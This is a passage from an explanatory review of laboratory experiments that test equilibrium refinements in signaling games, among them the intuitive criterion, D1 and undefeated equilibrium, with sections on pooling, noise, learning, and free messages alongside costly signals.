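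D1's inference would also have misled receivers in this game. To break the rejected equilibrium, a receiver has to be more than 75% sure that an unexpected signal comes from type 2, and D1 requires certainty. In the last five periods, a little under two-thirds of the senders who used that signal were type 2. By then the signal was common, so receivers could learn this proportion from experience.

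Banks and colleagues initially saw a tendency towards more refined equilibria, up to divinity, but warned that it varied from game to game. For example, the intuitive criterion accepts both equilibria in the divinity game, but together they made up only 53% of outcomes. Strategic stability did well in the game used to test it, where both types of sender get a payoff of 3 in the stable equilibrium and 2 in the other.

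Senders usually chose the equilibrium signal that paid their own type better, so the types separated when their interests differed. But in the D1 game, 71% of type 2 senders chose the signal with the lower equilibrium payoff. No single rule of thumb explained the senders' choices well, but when all the rules Banks and colleagues considered gave the same signal, senders chose it more than 80% of the time.

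### Separation against a pool that both types prefer

*Decision Making Under Information Asymmetry* (Schmidt and Buell, 2014) tested the intuitive criterion against undefeated equilibrium, which favours a pooling equilibrium if both types do better in it. The 228 subjects played firms and investors. A firm knew whether its market was big or small and chose how many stores to open. The investor saw the number of stores and estimated the firm's value, earning more the closer the estimate was to the true value.

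Subjects played the game with six sets of payoffs, once as a firm and once as an investor for each set, making 12 rounds in all, each with a new anonymous partner. A monitor read out the rules, and subjects saw the full game tree with both players' payoffs and the probability of each type. They received $15 plus an average bonus of $10.37.

In one set of payoffs, 35% of firms had a small market. The main possibilities for the firm were:

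| Stores and valuation | Big market | Small market |
|---|---|---|
| Separate: 7 stores if big, 4 if small | $0.67 | $0.52 |
| Pool on 5 stores, average valuation | $0.84 | $0.63 |
| 6 stores, highest valuation | $0.89 | $0.59 |

The equilibrium in which both types of firm open five stores fails the intuitive criterion. A small-market firm would lose by opening six, even if investors gave it the highest valuation, so an investor who sees six stores should conclude that the market is big. But both types prefer this equilibrium to the separating one, so it is undefeated.

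The Stiglitz critique also applies here. If investors expected big-market firms to open six stores, five stores would become a sign of a small market. A small-market firm that investors recognise as such gets $0.52 from opening four stores. It would get $0.59 from opening six if investors still took it for a big-market firm, so it would rather open six.

Subjects made 1,368 decisions as firms, of which 63.5% matched the pooling equilibrium and 20.9% the separating one. Choosing at random among the three options would have matched each equilibrium a third of the time. More decisions matched pooling than separating in all six sets of payoffs.

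Experience alone doesn't explain this, because pooling was already ahead by 56.1% to 24.6% in the first set of payoffs each subject saw. Confusion doesn't explain it either. Schmidt and Buell estimate that subjects who said they understood the game well pooled 66% of the time, compared with 51% for the others.

The size of the gain from pooling also mattered. When a change in payoffs reduced a big-market firm's gain from 25% to 11%, the share of such firms that pooled fell from 69% to 50%. The gain for small-market firms hardly changed, and about three-quarters of them pooled in both cases. Undefeated equilibrium doesn't predict the drop among big-market firms, since it depends on which equilibrium each type prefers, not how strongly.

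The experiment is a better test of which outcome firms prefer than of what investors infer. Only a big-market firm could open seven stores and only a small-market firm could open four. The software showed investors this, so they didn't need to infer a firm's type when firms separated. The inference that the criterion describes arises only at six stores, the middle option, which firms chose in about 15% of decisions. Schmidt and Buell mainly analyse firms' choices and earnings, rather than how investors valued firms that opened six stores.

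Investors could also choose only a low, a high or a "weighted" valuation. The weighted valuation was the average of the other two, weighted by the prior probabilities, which is the correct valuation in the pooling equilibrium. Including it as an option may have made pooling easier to find.

Undefeated equilibrium and Zeng's persuasiveness criterion select the same pooling equilibrium, so the results don't favour one over the other. The later version, *Experimental Evidence of Pooling Outcomes Under Information Asymmetry*, summarises the finding more simply as a preference for pooling when it is possible.

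*Equilibrium dominance in experimental financial markets* reports a similar pattern. Firms knew more than investors about the value of their projects and could burn money as a signal. The criterion often predicted badly when another sequential equilibrium was better for everyone. The outcome seemed to depend on how much a more valuable firm could earn by deviating if investors recognised it. This suggests that senders respond to the reward for a successful deviation, as the implied speech assumes. But investors based their bids mainly on what they had learned from firms' earlier signalling, rather than on the reasoning in the speech.

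### What subjects have the chance to learn

If subjects learn what signals mean from experience, the results should depend on the experience the design gives them. Fudenberg and Vespa (2019) tested this in *Learning Theory and Heterogeneous Play in a Signaling-Game Experiment*, using a game in which the sender chooses In or Out. Senders drew a new type every period in one treatment and kept the same type throughout in the other.

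As in the learning models, a sender who keeps the same type and always chooses Out can stay wrongly pessimistic about In. A sender whose type changes may choose In as one type, see the response, and use that knowledge as the other type. Learning theory therefore predicts that some senders can keep choosing Out by mistake only if types are fixed. As predicted, more senders chose Out in the fixed-type treatment.

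In Banks and colleagues' experiment, senders got a new type every period, and Schmidt and Buell also had every subject play both roles. Their subjects could therefore learn things that a worker with one level of ability, or a defendant with one case, could not, which affects how far these results apply outside the laboratory.

When signals are noisy, there may be no off-path beliefs for either criterion to restrict. De Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011), in *Noisy signaling*, varied the amount of noise in a game that always has a pooling equilibrium. If low-quality senders are common enough, the game also has a separating equilibrium when noise is moderate or high, but not when it is low.

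Where separating and pooling equilibria both existed, subjects moved from separating to pooling as the noise increased. With little noise, they separated even though no separating equilibrium existed, so refined beliefs can't explain the separation by selecting one. De Haan and colleagues explain it with a learning model that combines beliefs about others, imitation and repeating whatever has worked. *Noisy signaling* (2009), an earlier version, adds that high-quality senders who tried to separate sent higher signals when there was more noise.

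In *Signaling in Deterministic and Stochastic Settings*, Jeitschko and Normann (2011) compared a standard game, which has both pooling and separating equilibria, with a noisy one whose only equilibrium involves separation. Subjects signalled more in the noisy game. Together, the two experiments show that the direction of noise's effect depends on the game, as the theory of misread signals would suggest.

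### Free messages alongside a costly signal

Senders in the experiments described so far couldn't make a speech, so the results don't show what effect one would have. In *Money talks?*, De Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) let senders both send a free message and burn money. They used Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk, with types from 0 to 10 and a sender who wanted an action higher than the type by 1, 2 or 4, depending on the treatment.

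The experiment had 220 subjects and lasted 45 periods. Subjects kept the same role, learned the sender's type after each match, and could look up recent results for everyone in their group of ten. Receivers therefore had plenty of evidence about what messages and burned money had meant before.

Senders relied mainly on messages and exaggerated their types, and receivers allowed for the exaggeration. When the players' interests were fairly close, receivers still learned more than the most informative standard cheap-talk equilibrium predicts. In the last 20 periods, the correlation between messages and actions was 0.94 when the sender wanted an action 1 higher than the receiver did, 0.82 when the difference was 2, and 0.45 when it was 4.

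Senders burned money mostly as a last resort. Those with types above about 7.5, who had little room left to exaggerate, did so more as the conflict of interest grew. Burning money added credibility, as senders who did it exaggerated less and receivers discounted their messages less.

The best-fitting equilibrium comes from a later model by Kartik, in which lying lowers the sender's payoff. Lower types reveal themselves through moderately exaggerated messages, and the highest types all send the highest message without burning money. Monotonic D1 rules out this pooling, because the highest type could burn a little money and the receiver would have to infer that the sender was that type. De Haan and colleagues also tested an equilibrium in which the high types burn enough money to separate, but it fitted worse because subjects burned far less than it predicted.

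The finding about lying also affects how to interpret messages in the laboratory. If subjects dislike lying, they have a reason to avoid false claims even when lying costs no money. Receivers may then be right to give claims some credit before they have any experience of them. Clark and Fudenberg's model gives a different reason for trust, which is that false claims die out because they don't benefit the sender.

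In another treatment, senders could burn money throughout but could send messages only after the first 20 periods. Once they could send messages, they behaved much like senders who had been able to do both from the start. This suggests that the preference for messages didn't depend on having them from the beginning.

But the treatment doesn't test the implied speech. A test would need subjects to settle first on an equilibrium that the intuitive criterion rejects, such as pooling on quiche. Some groups could then let senders attach "I'm surly" to an order of beer, while other groups played the same game without messages. None of these experiments makes that comparison.
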